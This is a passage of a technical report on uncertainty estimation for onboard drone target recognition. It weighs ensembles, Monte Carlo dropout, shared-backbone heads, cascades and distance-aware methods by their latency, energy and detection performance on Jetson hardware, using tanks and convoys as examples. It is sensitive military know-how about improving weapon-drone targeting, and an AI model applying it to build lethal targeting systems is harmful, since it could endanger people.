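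Training happens on the ground, so it uses none of the drone's power, but it can take weeks. In *Stochastic-YOLO* (2020), Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of five YOLOv3 detectors on a pair of desktop graphics cards. Each member took 200 epochs of about 35 minutes, or nearly five days, so training all five in succession would take about 24 days. For the dropout version, they inserted dropout into one trained detector. When they also trained it further, that took 50 more epochs of about 48 minutes, or 40 hours. With an ensemble, a developer that retrains between missions, as Scaleout proposes, would have to train M networks at each full retraining and send out all M instead of one.

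Dropout does not have to repeat the whole network. Azevedo and colleagues put it only near the end, before the last two layers of each of the detector's three output branches. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass, so the software can compute it once, store it and repeat only the rest:

time = t_before + M × t_after

If 90% of the work comes before the first dropout layer, ten predictions take as long as 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 ordinary passes. But all ten predictions start from the same features, so if the early layers turn a T-62 and a T-72 into nearly the same list of numbers, randomness in the last layers may not reveal the difference.

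A two-stage recogniser can also reduce the added computation by running the detector once and repeating only the classifier. It then needs M classifier passes for each object the detector marks, so the uncertainty check would take longer when more vehicles are in view, as in a convoy. On an Orin Nano at its fastest setting, where ViT-Base takes about 6 ms per image, five passes per vehicle would take about 32 ms for one vehicle and about 127 ms for four.

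When the detector itself runs more than once, the software must also match boxes from different passes to the same object. Müller and colleagues grouped the final boxes by position and label. Azevedo and colleagues averaged the ten versions of each candidate box before removing overlapping boxes, so the removal step had no more boxes to compare than usual.

### Ten networks on a Jetson AGX Orin

In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) measured the resource use of repeated passes and ensembles on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin in its 30 W mode. Their networks estimated the distance to every point in an image. A target classifier would have different timings, but its resource use should multiply in the same way. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifier crops, and the figures are averages over 100 indoor video sequences.

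The larger of the two networks used for these measurements has a ResNet50 backbone, which is also common in image classifiers. The paper reports what uncertainty estimation adds beyond a single prediction, so an ensemble of ten counts as nine extra passes.

| | One network | Added by the other nine | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 27 ms | 252 ms | 279 ms |
| Energy per image | about 206 mJ | 1,857 mJ | about 2,063 mJ |
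| GPU power while running | about 7.6 W | 7.4 W | about 7.4 W |
| Memory for the networks | 138 MB | 1,245 MB | 1,383 MB |

(The single network's energy and power follow from the paper's statement that uncertainty accounts for 90% of the ensemble's energy. Sudhakar and colleagues measured memory on a desktop graphics card instead of the Jetson, but the same weights should take up the same space on either.)

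The simple model fits well. Each extra member took 28 ms, compared with 27 ms for the first, and used exactly as much additional memory as one network. All ten would take up about a sixth of the 8 GB on an Orin Nano, so memory is still not the obstacle.

Power draw during processing barely changes, because each network loads the GPU about equally and an ensemble just keeps it busy for longer. The first effect is therefore a lower frame rate. One network can process every image from a 30-frame-per-second camera, while ten process only 3.6 images a second. At 30 images a second, the single network averages 6.2 W because the GPU idles between frames. The ensemble runs continuously at 7.4 W. Over a 20-minute flight, the extra 1.2 W requires about 2 g of battery, assuming the battery stores 200 Wh/kg and the drone can use all of it.

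Keeping 30 frames a second would take far more power. At the measured energy per image, the ensemble needs an extra 1.857 J × 30, or about 56 W, which adds 93 g of battery for the same flight. With only 75% of the battery usable, as assumed earlier, the added battery weighs 124 g. On a hovering drone that uses 150 W to carry each kilogram, this rises to 186 g because carrying the added battery also takes power.

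These masses apply only if the computer can run the ensemble fast enough. The ensemble would have to run more than eight times faster than it did in the 30 W mode, and its GPU alone would draw 62 W, more than the whole AGX Orin draws at its highest setting. The drone would need several modules or a much larger one. It would also need a cooler with a thermal resistance below 1 °C per watt in air at 40 °C, about a quarter that of the small drone cooler described earlier. Counting only the battery therefore gives a weight estimate for the ensemble that is far too low.

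FastDepth, the lighter of the two networks, reduces all these figures but follows the same pattern. A single network took 12 ms and 15.8 MB. An ensemble of ten added 112 ms, 608 mJ and 143 MB, for a total of 124 ms, or about 8 images a second. Two members would fit in a 33 ms frame. Three would use about as much energy as one pass of the larger network, so a designer could consider replacing one large network with a few small ones, if the small ones are accurate enough.

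Ten passes with dropout used 1,854 mJ more than a single prediction, almost the same as the ensemble, but added only 0.01 MB of memory. That extra energy was probably avoidable, because Sudhakar and colleagues applied dropout only to the decoder, the second half of the network, so the first half produced identical results every time. Their software probably recomputed those results on each pass, since dropout used nearly as much energy as the ensemble. Storing them once, as Azevedo and colleagues did, should have made dropout use noticeably less energy than the ensemble. A buyer who receives a high energy figure for Monte Carlo dropout should ask where the dropout layers are and whether the software repeats the work before them.

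Klein reports the same multiplication of running time on much smaller processors, the Arm CPU cores found in many embedded boards. LeNet-5, a tiny network for reading handwritten digits, took 8.17 ms for a batch of 128 images on a Cortex-A72, and ten such networks took 81.69 ms. Apart from rounding, the ratio is ten in every row of the table, so Klein may have multiplied the time for one network instead of timing all ten, which makes the Jetson measurements better evidence.

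### When a batch is cheaper than separate passes

A GPU can run the M passes together by processing M copies of the same crop as a batch. Batching video normally makes early frames wait for later ones, but copies of one image are all available at once. With dropout, each copy needs its own random selection of units. The stochastic-depth algorithm from Müller and colleagues already makes a separate random choice for every item in the batch.

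Running M copies of an input as one batch can take less than M times as long as one pass because the chip reads the weights from memory once and uses them for every copy. A small network working on a small image also leaves much of the GPU idle, and the extra copies can use that capacity. If one pass already keeps the processor busy, batching saves little time.

Klein measured a large time saving. A version of LeNet-5 with ten heads on one shared backbone took 0.51 ms for one image on the Cortex-A72 and 0.91 ms for eight, which is less than twice as long. But LeNet-5 needs only about 280,000 multiplications per image, tens of thousands of times fewer than ViT-Base.

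Processing images in batches saved large detectors little or no time in *Replication Study and Benchmarking of Real-Time Object Detection Models* (2024), which timed them on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone took 0.029 seconds for one image and 0.398 seconds for a batch of sixteen, 14% less than sixteen separate runs. With a Swin backbone, the times were 0.016 and 0.307 seconds, so the batch was slower than separate runs.

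Scaleout's small detector lies between these cases. It is far lighter than Faster R-CNN, but the Orin Nano's GPU is also far smaller than an RTX 4090 and reaches full load sooner. The hardware rating limits how much time batching can save. If a network already reaches a third of that rating with one image at a time, as ViT-Base did on the Orin Nano, even a perfectly efficient batch of ten takes at least a third as long as ten separate passes. At that ratio, ten 30 ms passes would take at least 100 ms as a batch, three times the frame budget.

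Running passes in parallel helps ensembles less than dropout. Ensemble members have different weights, so the chip has to read each member's weights from memory and can't run the members as an ordinary batch. Software can run several members side by side or merge their matching layers into larger operations, but this helps only if the GPU has idle capacity. On the AGX Orin, each extra member adds 28 ms, with no sign of such a saving.

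A batch also needs memory for the intermediate results of all M copies and does not reduce the number of multiplications, so its energy saving may be smaller than its time saving. An evaluator should ask for both figures, measured on the actual module at the batch size the system will use in flight.

### Five, ten and twenty passes on a moving drone

Scaleout's drone needed about 30 ms per frame while flying at 20 m/s. The table shows how long one answer would take with several passes through the network in succession. The middle columns count the full 30 ms for every pass. The last two columns apply if the network takes only half of that time and the other steps run once.

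| Passes | Delay, repeating all 30 ms | Distance travelled | Delay, repeating only 15 ms | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 ms | 0.6 m | 30 ms | 0.6 m |
| 5 | 150 ms | 3 m | 90 ms | 1.8 m |
| 10 | 300 ms | 6 m | 165 ms | 3.3 m |
| 20 | 600 ms | 12 m | 315 ms | 6.3 m |

Even in the favourable version, five passes take nearly three frames. The row for 20 passes is relevant because Müller and colleagues used that many in all their best dropout settings, including the one for YOLOv8x, the largest model in the detector family that Scaleout used. They worked on a desktop RTX 3090 and published no running times, but they state that delay grows in proportion to the number of passes, which they consider acceptable for offline analysis but a difficulty for real-time use.

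netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* (2025), a report on an Austrian edge-computing project, does give speeds for a small detector. YOLO11n ran at about 750 frames a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and at about 200 with Monte Carlo dropout. On a server CPU, it fell from 21 frames a second to fewer than 7. Dropout therefore made each frame take between three and four times as long. The report does not give the number of passes, so these ratios cannot predict the cost of ten passes on a Jetson. They do show that a fast processor can hide the problem. At 200 frames a second, the slowed detector still has time to spare with a 30-frame camera, while the same slowdown on the CPU makes it unusable for live video.

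The drone's steering loop cannot wait 300 ms for an update, so a designer would run one ordinary pass on every frame for tracking and use the remaining time to run the repeated passes on a stored image.

At the rate worked out earlier, one extra 30 ms pass every third of a second, five passes on one stored image would take about 1.7 seconds, in which time the drone flies 33 m. Ten passes would take 3.3 seconds, or 67 m of flight. If a pass needs only 15 ms, these times and distances halve. Such delays might be acceptable in a slow survey of parked vehicles, but a vehicle glimpsed between trees would be out of sight before its score arrived. Running a different ensemble member on each new frame would avoid the long wait, but the members would then be processing different images.

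## Cheaper ways to keep several predictions

A full ensemble repeats the whole network for every prediction, including steps that give similar results each time. Methods that need less compute share those steps, spread the passes over several frames, or run them only for some targets. All of them still treat disagreement between predictions as the sign of an unfamiliar target, but predictions that share more of a network also tend to share its mistakes.

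### One backbone, several heads

A sub-ensemble has one backbone and several heads. The onboard computer turns the crop into features once, gives the features to every head, and measures how much the heads disagree. If the backbone takes a share b of the time for an ordinary pass, M heads take:

time in passes = b + M × (1 − b)

If the backbone takes 90% of the running time, ten heads take as long as 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 passes instead of 10. Dropout confined to the last layers saves the same amount. A 30 ms network would still need 57 ms, or nearly two frames. Scaleout's drone has 3 ms free, so nine extra heads would fit only if each ran in a third of a millisecond, about 1% of a pass.

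A head can be much smaller than the backbone. ViT-Base describes an image with 768 numbers, so a single-layer head for ten vehicle types needs 7,680 multiplications, compared with about 17 billion for the backbone. Klein put ten heads on LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network, and ran a batch of 128 images in 7.94 ms on a Cortex-A72 processor, compared with 8.17 ms for one ordinary network. The heads add 2.7% to the operations, so the slight speed-up probably comes from how the compiler tuned each version. On the newer Cortex-A76, the heads made the network 16% slower. On an even smaller two-layer network, ten heads tripled the operations because there was little backbone to share.

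Branching earlier in the network takes more computation. Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, used dropout only in the later layers of a network that outlines people in images. On the CPU of a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker module than the Orin Nano, one pass took 0.9 seconds. Three full dropout passes took 2.8 seconds, but only 1.4 when the software ran the early layers once and reused the result. Those times imply about 0.65 seconds for the shared early layers and 0.25 for each branch, so ten branches would take about 3.2 seconds, as long as three and a half single passes.

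Rock and colleagues also dropped whole feature maps (the grids of numbers that a layer passes on) instead of scattered units. Software can skip the calculations for a dropped map, which it can't easily do with scattered zeros. They reported a preliminary speed-up of up to 3.8 times at a dropout rate of 75%. However, high dropout rates reduced accuracy unless the network was larger, so the researchers tripled its width. Tripling the width multiplies the work in most layers by about nine, so even with maps dropped, the wide network may be slower than the narrow one it replaces.

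As with dropout in the last layers, heads on a shared backbone cannot reveal a difference that is missing from the features. Where the features do differ, training can push the heads apart. Klein describes a method by Steger and colleagues that adds a penalty whenever two heads behave alike on a chosen set of images. The similarity of heads i and j is:

similarity = exp(−d / ν)

Here d is the distance between the heads' outputs on those images, and ν sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical heads and falls towards 0 as their outputs diverge.

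The repelled heads separated handwritten digits from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.990 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.977 for a single network. A harder test was to separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits, which is the same problem as telling a tractor from a T-72 obscured by smoke. On that test the heads scored 0.96, the ensemble 0.94 and the single network 0.76.

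The developer has to choose the images on which the heads are trained to give different predictions. Using the training images would create uncertainty about familiar targets, so the method uses other images or scrambled ones. Klein warns that a poor choice can reduce accuracy or fail to make the heads' predictions differ. Scrambled pieces of vehicle pictures are far from the training data, so heads that give different predictions for them might still all classify an unseen tank variant as a T-72.

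A developer who starts from a large pretrained backbone may have to share it among several predictions. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026), in *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models*, excluded full ensembles from their tests of a large distance-estimating network because each member would have had to start from random weights, which would have discarded the pretraining. They instead attached several new heads to the pretrained backbone and trained one randomly chosen head on each batch of images, so that the heads would learn from different examples.

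### Members that share weights

BatchEnsemble keeps one full set of weights and gives each member a cheap way to modify it. If w(i, j) is a shared weight, member m uses:

w_m(i, j) = w(i, j) × r_m(i) × s_m(j)

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights. Each member adds only two lists of 1,000 numbers, r and s, so ten members add 2% to the storage.

BatchEnsemble hardly reduces computation, because each member sends differently scaled numbers through the shared weights and the chip has to repeat the million multiplications every time. On the Jetson AGX Orin, Sudhakar and colleagues found that a ten-member BatchEnsemble added 1,580 mJ per image, 15% less than the 1,857 mJ an ordinary ensemble added. It added only 2 MB of memory, compared with 1,245 MB. Small drones with small recognisers rarely lack memory, so BatchEnsemble would make more sense for the large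 image-and-text models that fill half an Orin Nano's memory with a single copy.

Ahmed and colleagues proposed in 2024 to give each member its own normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, and to share everything else. These layers also contain very few weights. But the members' values differ after the first normalisation layer, so every later layer has to run once per member. As with dropout, running the members as a batch saves time only if the processor has idle capacity.

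Two other designs do cut the computation. MIMO (multiple input, multiple output) trains one network on, say, four different images at once, and each of its four heads learns to label one of them. In use, the software feeds in four copies of the same crop and gets four predictions from a single pass. The four classifiers have to share the capacity of one network.

Packed-Ensembles divide a network into narrow members that run side by side in one pass. If there are M members, each α/M times as wide as the original, each needs about (α/M)² of the original computation, so together they need:

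total computation = M × (α/M)² = α²/M

With M = 4 and α = 2, each member is half as wide as the original network, and the whole set needs the same amount of computation as one ordinary network. Raising α to 3 increases the computation to 2.25 times that of one network, and raising it to 4 gives a full ensemble.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, compares these designs. The operation counts below are for four-member versions of a time-series classifier, but the ratios should be similar for images. The near and far columns are for ViT-Base trained on ImageNet. The last column is for a network that labels every pixel of synthetic driving scenes, some of which contain unfamiliar objects.

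| Method | Operations (one network = 1) | AUROC, far | AUROC, near | AUROC, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.908 | 0.780 | 0.813 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.0 | 0.921 | 0.788 | 0.840 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4.0 | – | – | 0.834 |
| MIMO | 1.02 | 0.891 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1.01 | 0.898 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

The two low-compute designs, Packed-Ensembles and MIMO, gave disappointing results. On ImageNet, Packed-Ensembles detected both near and far images less well than one ordinary network, and MIMO did worse on far images and not meaningfully better on near ones. In the driving scenes, Packed-Ensembles improved on one network by about half as much as a full ensemble did, while MIMO again did worse. Lafage and colleagues suspect that the member networks in Packed-Ensembles were too small. BatchEnsemble nearly matched the full ensemble at detection but labelled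 familiar objects less accurately. Its average overlap with the correct regions was 65%, compared with 72% for one network and 75% for the full ensemble.

Even the full ensemble, which needed three separately pretrained members, gained only about 0.01 on ImageNet. A buyer told that a recogniser "contains an ensemble" should therefore ask how its AUROC compares with that of a single network of the same total size. Running time also depends on more than the operation count. Narrow layers side by side can leave parts of a GPU idle, so a packed network may take noticeably longer than the one it replaces.

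### A different member on each frame

Most vehicles appear in many successive frames of a drone's video, so the drone can run a different ensemble member on each frame. At 30 frames a second, five members all process the vehicle within a sixth of a second, in which time a drone flying at 20 m/s moves 3.3 m. Running five 30 ms passes on one stored image in the spare time took 1.7 seconds. All the members still have to fit in memory, and each frame's label is slightly less reliable than an ensemble's average because it comes from a single network.

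The members also see slightly different pictures, so the software has to decide how much of the disagreement comes from the change of view. Sudhakar and colleagues solve this for distance estimation with a method called Uncertainty from Motion, or UfM. Their first version stored every estimated point in three dimensions, and in a room the points could take up more than 100 MB. The newer version, UfM*, groups points into blobs and works as follows:

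1. It runs one network on the new frame to estimate the distance to every pixel.
2. It groups neighbouring pixels into three-dimensional blobs, each with a centre, a size and a shape.
3. It uses the camera's known movement to work out where blobs from earlier frames should now appear, and pairs them with new blobs that overlap them in the image.
4. It measures how far apart the paired blobs are in space. If all the estimates were right, they would coincide.
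5. It averages these gaps over time and converts them into an uncertainty for each pixel.

Fewer than 700 blobs were enough for a room, and they took up tens of kilobytes.

The method doesn't need an ensemble, because a single network's estimates also shift as the camera moves. The lowest-energy version that Sudhakar and colleagues recommend uses one network with an extra output for aleatoric uncertainty. It added 61 mJ per image, about 3% of what the ten-member ensemble added. With the ordinary pass that both need included, its total energy is roughly 10 to 13% of the ensemble's. The added work also occupies two CPU cores for about 23 ms, which an Orin Nano that is already compressing video may not have to spare.

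Its uncertainty was still better calibrated than the ensemble's, meaning it matched the actual errors more closely. Averaged over 100 indoor videos, its two calibration errors were both 0.13, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for the ensemble. Alternating between ten members gave 0.12 and 0.13. Running all ten on every frame and then comparing views used 1,810 mJ and gave 0.12 and 0.15, so alternating did not worsen calibration in this test.

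UfM* is unsuited to moving targets because it assumes that nothing in the scene moves. A truck driving at 10 m/s travels a third of a metre between frames. The software would treat that movement as disagreement between predictions and might flag every moving vehicle, familiar or not. UfM* also needs the camera's position and direction for each frame. Modest errors in these did little harm, but larger ones made the uncertainty estimates worse. Skipping frames also made the estimates worse, because successive views overlapped less.

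A target recogniser could avoid the geometry by following each vehicle with its tracker and comparing class probabilities instead of distances. Sudhakar and colleagues mention a similar earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2018), which follows pixels from frame to frame and compares the labels that dropout passes give them. Following pixels handles movement, but it requires an extra network that adds running time and introduces its own errors.

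When Sudhakar and colleagues tested their indoor networks outdoors, almost none of the distance estimates were accurate and the errors were extremely large. Yet the uncertainty estimates from both UfM* and the full ensemble were far too low. Disagreement between predictions can only be as large as the spread of answers a network can give, and an unfamiliar scene does not always widen that spread. If a network's estimates varied by one metre but were wrong by a hundred, the disagreement would still be only one metre.

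Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, compare successive outputs of one classifier. Their method runs on microcontrollers, chips with tens or hundreds of kilobytes of working memory. The software stores the outputs for the last 16 images and compares the newest with those one, two and four steps earlier. It calculates the change in class probabilities (D), the similarity of the features (S), the share of earlier labels that match the new one (c) and the classifier's current lack of confidence (m). The score is:

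U = σ(w₁D + w₂(1 − S) + w₃(1 − c) + w₄m + b)

The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The developer fits the weights w and the constant b in advance, on labelled examples that include corrupted or unfamiliar ones.

In a test on small colour photographs, this score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for a deep ensemble and 0.88 for plain confidence. The ensemble did not fit on the smaller of the two chips. The paper is inconsistent about the speed gain over the ensemble on the larger chip, giving 31 to 38% in one passage and 22% in another.

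However, the test streams joined separate images, which differs from video of a single vehicle. If the classifier labels an unseen T-62 as a T-72 in frame after frame, the probabilities, features and labels all stay steady. Three of the four quantities then indicate a familiar target, and only the confidence term can raise the score.

The threshold could also cause trouble, because Lamaakal and colleagues let it follow recent scores and by default limit abstentions to 15% of inputs in the long run. If half the vehicles in an area were unfamiliar, a recogniser with that limit would have to accept at least 70% of the unfamiliar ones. A threshold that the developer fixes before the mission is safer for target recognition.

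### Why five looks are not five chances

Suppose a recogniser misses an unfamiliar vehicle 40% of the time on a single look, and raises a flag if any of five looks exceeds the threshold. If the looks were independent, it would miss the vehicle all five times only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the time. Successive frames are far from independent, so the real miss rate is likely to be higher.

| Five looks at each unfamiliar vehicle | Missed on one look | Missed on all five |
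|---|---|---|
| Every look is independent | 40% | 1% |
| A quarter of vehicles are always missed, the rest 20% of the time | 40% | 25% |
| Every look gives the same result | 40% | 40% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because another look helps with smoke or a bad angle but rarely with a vehicle that closely resembles a trained class. A tester can't distinguish the three rows from a single-frame miss rate alone, and has to group the frames by vehicle and count how many vehicles are never flagged.

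Extra looks also create extra false alarms. If each look wrongly flags 5% of familiar vehicles, five independent looks will flag 23% of them at least once. Requiring three flags out of five cuts that to about 0.1%, but then 32% of unfamiliar vehicles are missed even with independent looks, only slightly better than the 40% missed with a single look. Averaging the five scores before applying a threshold usually keeps more information than counting flags.

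Spacing the looks out makes them more useful. The aircraft flies only about 3 m during five consecutive frames, so the picture hardly changes. It flies 100 m in five seconds, so five looks spread over that time may show the vehicle from another side, if there is time to wait. Using a different ensemble member for each look also adds some variety, although members trained on the same pictures still share many mistakes.

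### Saving the ensemble for doubtful targets

Running the ensemble only on crops saves a good deal of computation, even without other changes. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels has about an eighth as many pixels as a 640 by 640 frame, a common input size for YOLO detectors. If a network's computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, ten passes over one crop require about as much computation as 1.2 passes over the frame.

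A cascade goes further and runs the ensemble only on crops that a cheap first score marks as doubtful. If it sends a share q of targets to an M-member ensemble, the average cost per target is:

average passes = 1 + q × M

If the ensemble has five members and one target in ten is sent on to it, the average is 1.5 passes per target. But a doubtful target needs six passes, which take about 38 ms for ViT-Base on an Orin Nano, longer than one frame. Doubtful targets tend to arrive together, because one cloud of smoke can cover an entire convoy. The time budget therefore has to allow for the worst case, or the software needs a queue and a rule for vehicles that leave the picture before their turn.

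Xia and Bouganis (2023) designed cascades that re-examine an input only if its first score falls in a window around the threshold. The software immediately flags inputs that score above the window and accepts those that score below it. This works if the ensemble would rarely have changed those decisions.

For unfamiliar targets, that condition can fail badly. In the invented example of three ensemble members, the first was 65% confident about the smoky T-72 and 90% confident about the tractor. A cascade that ran the other members only when confidence fell below 80% would run them on the tank, which did not need the extra check. It would accept the tractor as a T-72 without running the better members, so it would miss any disagreement.

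The first score therefore limits what the whole cascade can detect. If it passes half of all unfamiliar vehicles as safe, the cascade misses at least half, however good the ensemble is. On one dataset, the ship classifiers of Awais and colleagues tended to assign higher confidence to unfamiliar tankers than to familiar ships, so a cascade triggered by low confidence would run the ensemble mostly on familiar ships.

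One remedy is to run the full ensemble once on every vehicle the tracker picks up, whatever the first score, and use the cascade only for later looks. Each vehicle would then be checked at least once for disagreement between the ensemble's members. Five ViT-Base passes take about 32 ms, which a module with 3 ms free per frame could spread over eleven frames, or a little over a third of a second.

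### Chips that sample in hardware

Ordinary processors spend time generating random numbers and moving intermediate results in and out of memory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the developer can configure, can avoid some of this. The developer can place random-number generators next to the multipliers, keep the shared features on the chip, and skip the multiplications for dropped units. FPGAs are a mature technology and common in military electronics, but developers have to custom-build the sampling circuit and update it whenever the network changes. A drone built around a Jetson would also need room, power and cooling for a second chip.

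Analogue chips compute with physical quantities such as voltage or light, which are naturally noisy. Designers normally try to suppress this noise, but Klein and collaborators used it as the source of randomness in a prototype that computes with light. To multiply a signal by a weight, the chip dims the light by a set amount. Changing that amount is slow, so the weights stay fixed and the randomness comes from fluctuations in the light's brightness.

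The prototype had too few weights for a normal layer, so the team built the random part of a small digit-reading network from averaging steps, which need few weights. They trained the network only on the digits 0 to 8, and mutual information clearly separated the unseen 9s from the familiar digits. The experiment demonstrates the principle, but the chip is still far from being able to run a vehicle recogniser through heat and vibration.

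Standard chips can calculate the spread of predictions directly, without sampling, but this isn't necessarily fast. Klein tested a method that carries an average and a variance through every layer in a single pass. For 128 images on a Cortex-A72, it took 151 ms with LeNet-5, compared with 8 ms for ten heads on a shared backbone. It also detected unfamiliar images less well, with an AUROC of 0.966 compared with 0.995. Suppliers of special chips or methods should have to beat this kind of shared-backbone design on an ordinary module, since ten full passes are much easier to beat.

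## Distance-aware networks that need one pass

An ensemble's uncertainty score comes from disagreement between predictions, so the computer has to produce several. A single network can instead use the features its backbone already computes for each crop, which are a list of numbers. The software compares these with the features of the training images, and if they are far from those of every training image, the target is probably of a new type. Comparing two lists takes far less computation than a second pass through the network.

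A network is distance-aware if its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data. An ordinary softmax classifier usually lacks this property.

### How confidence can rise far from the data

Suppose a backbone produces only two features. T-72s cluster around (2, 0) and trucks around (−2, 0), and the head's logits are x for "T-72" and −x for "truck", where x is the first feature. Softmax then gives:

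p(T-72) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2x)]

| Vehicle | Features | Softmax "T-72" | Distance to nearest cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical T-72 | (2, 0) | 98.2% | 0 |
| Vehicle halfway between the clusters | (0, 0) | 50% | 2 |
| Tractor | (10, 0) | over 99.999% | 8 |
| Bulldozer | (2, 20) | 98.2% | 20 |

The head in effect draws a line at x = 0 between the two classes. Confidence depends only on how far a vehicle lies from that line, so the bulldozer scores the same as a real T-72 and the tractor scores higher. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason typical classifiers are not distance-aware.

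Ensembles can have the same weakness. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on two crescent-shaped clusters of points. Its members all separated the clusters with nearly the same diagonal line, so the ensemble was uncertain along that line and confident everywhere else, even far from the data.

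Liu and colleagues also worked out what a classifier should do if it knew the probability q that an input belongs to the kind of data it was trained on. The best protection against the worst case is to mix its normal answer with an even spread over all K classes:

p(class k) = q × p_trained(k) + (1 − q) / K

A network with three classes might label a tractor a "T-72" with 98% confidence. If the probability q that the image comes from the training distribution is 0.1, and the three classes are treated as equally likely otherwise, that confidence falls to about 40%. Since q is unknown, distance from the training data is a practical substitute.

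### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest method works on a network that has already been trained. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*:

1. The developer runs every training image through the network once and records its features.
2. For each class c, the developer averages the features to get a mean, μ_c.
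3. The developer calculates one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
4. On board, the software compares a new crop's features f with each class mean:

D_c² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

5. The smallest of these squared distances is the uncertainty score.

The matrix makes a difference because some departures from the average are normal. Suppose that within each class the first feature has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. For a crop that differs from a class mean by a in the first feature and b in the second, the formula becomes:

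D² = a² − 2ab + 2b²

Put the T-72 mean at (6, 4) and the truck mean at (0, 0).

| Vehicle | Features | Ordinary distance to T-72 mean | D² to T-72 | D² to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 (familiar) | (8, 5) | 2.24 | 2 | 34 |
| Tractor (unfamiliar) | (4, 5) | 2.24 | 10 | 26 |
| T-62 (unfamiliar) | (7, 4.5) | 1.12 | 0.5 | 26.5 |

The T-72 and the tractor are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance. The tank's two features are both above average, which is common because they tend to rise together, while the tractor has one high and one low, which is rare. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of genuine T-72s and flags the tractor.

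A softmax head would have accepted the tractor. Lee and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of the same form as a softmax head. If both classes are equally common, the tractor would be classified as a T-72 with 99.97% probability. That probability depends only on the difference between the two squared distances, 26 and 10, so it doesn't reflect that both are large.

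The method fails on the T-62, which lies closer to the T-72 mean than the real T-72 does, so any threshold that flags the T-62 would also flag the real T-72.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, which are far inputs. Using the plain distance instead of softmax confidence raised AUROC from 0.899 to 0.939 and cut FPR95 from 68% to 45%. With two additions to the method, the paper reached its best result, an AUROC of 0.991 and an FPR95 of 4%.

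The first addition combines distances measured at several layers, which still needs only one pass and reached 0.984 by itself. The second alters each image slightly to move it closer to the nearest class before scoring it. The computer has to work backwards through the network to find the right change, then run the network again on the altered image, which together typically take as long as three more forward passes. The published algorithm repeats this for every layer it scores. A supplier that quotes the best figure should therefore not call the check single-pass.

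The researchers also tuned these additions on 1,000 sample images from each unfamiliar set, which a military developer usually cannot do. Tuning on deliberately distorted familiar images instead gave worse results. For a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8% to 58%.

Later work found that the plain distance also works much better on some networks than on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this to the magnitude of the feature list, which varies so much in some networks that the features do not fit the Gaussian assumption. They divide each feature list by its magnitude before calculating any means or distances. This consistently improved detection in tests on 44 networks, and it adds almost no computation on board.

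### Feature collapse

A distance formula can't detect an unfamiliar vehicle if the backbone gives it the same features as a known one. Researchers call this feature collapse, and ordinary training encourages it. A network trained to separate T-72s from trucks could get nearly every label right by detecting tracks alone. Training wouldn't require it to preserve other details, so a tracked tractor could end up at a distance of zero from the T-72 mean.

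The usual remedy is to limit how far the backbone can squeeze or stretch the distance between any two images. If h(x) stands for the features of image x, and ‖ ‖ for the size of a difference, the limits are:

L₁ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

This is a bi-Lipschitz condition. The left side keeps different images from landing on the same features, and the right side prevents a trivial change in the image from causing a large change in the features.

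Residual connections make the left side easier to satisfy. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction g(x) to its input instead of replacing it:

output = x + g(x)

Suppose two inputs are 10 units apart, and g's corrections to them can differ by at most 0.3 times that distance, or 3 units. The outputs must then be between 7 and 13 units apart, so the block can't merge them. If this factor is at most α in every block, n blocks together keep a distance between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times its original size. These limits loosen quickly with depth. With α = 0.3, 12 blocks could shrink a distance 72-fold.

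Spectral normalisation limits g. A layer's weights form a matrix, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. After each training step, the software estimates this norm, λ. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, the software multiplies all the layer's weights by c/λ. With a limit of 0.95, a layer with a norm of 3 would have its weights multiplied by about 0.32. The finished network can store the reduced weights, so this step need not add any computation on board.

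The theory requires limits below 1, but image networks rarely use them. Liu and colleagues set c to 6 because lower limits on convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, reduced accuracy. They suspect that the software only loosely controls the true norm of these layers, and that other parts of the network rescale it. *probly* (2026), a paper on a library of uncertainty methods, still uses 6. The inequality therefore explains the idea behind the method but does not guarantee that a real recogniser will keep a tractor apart from a tank.

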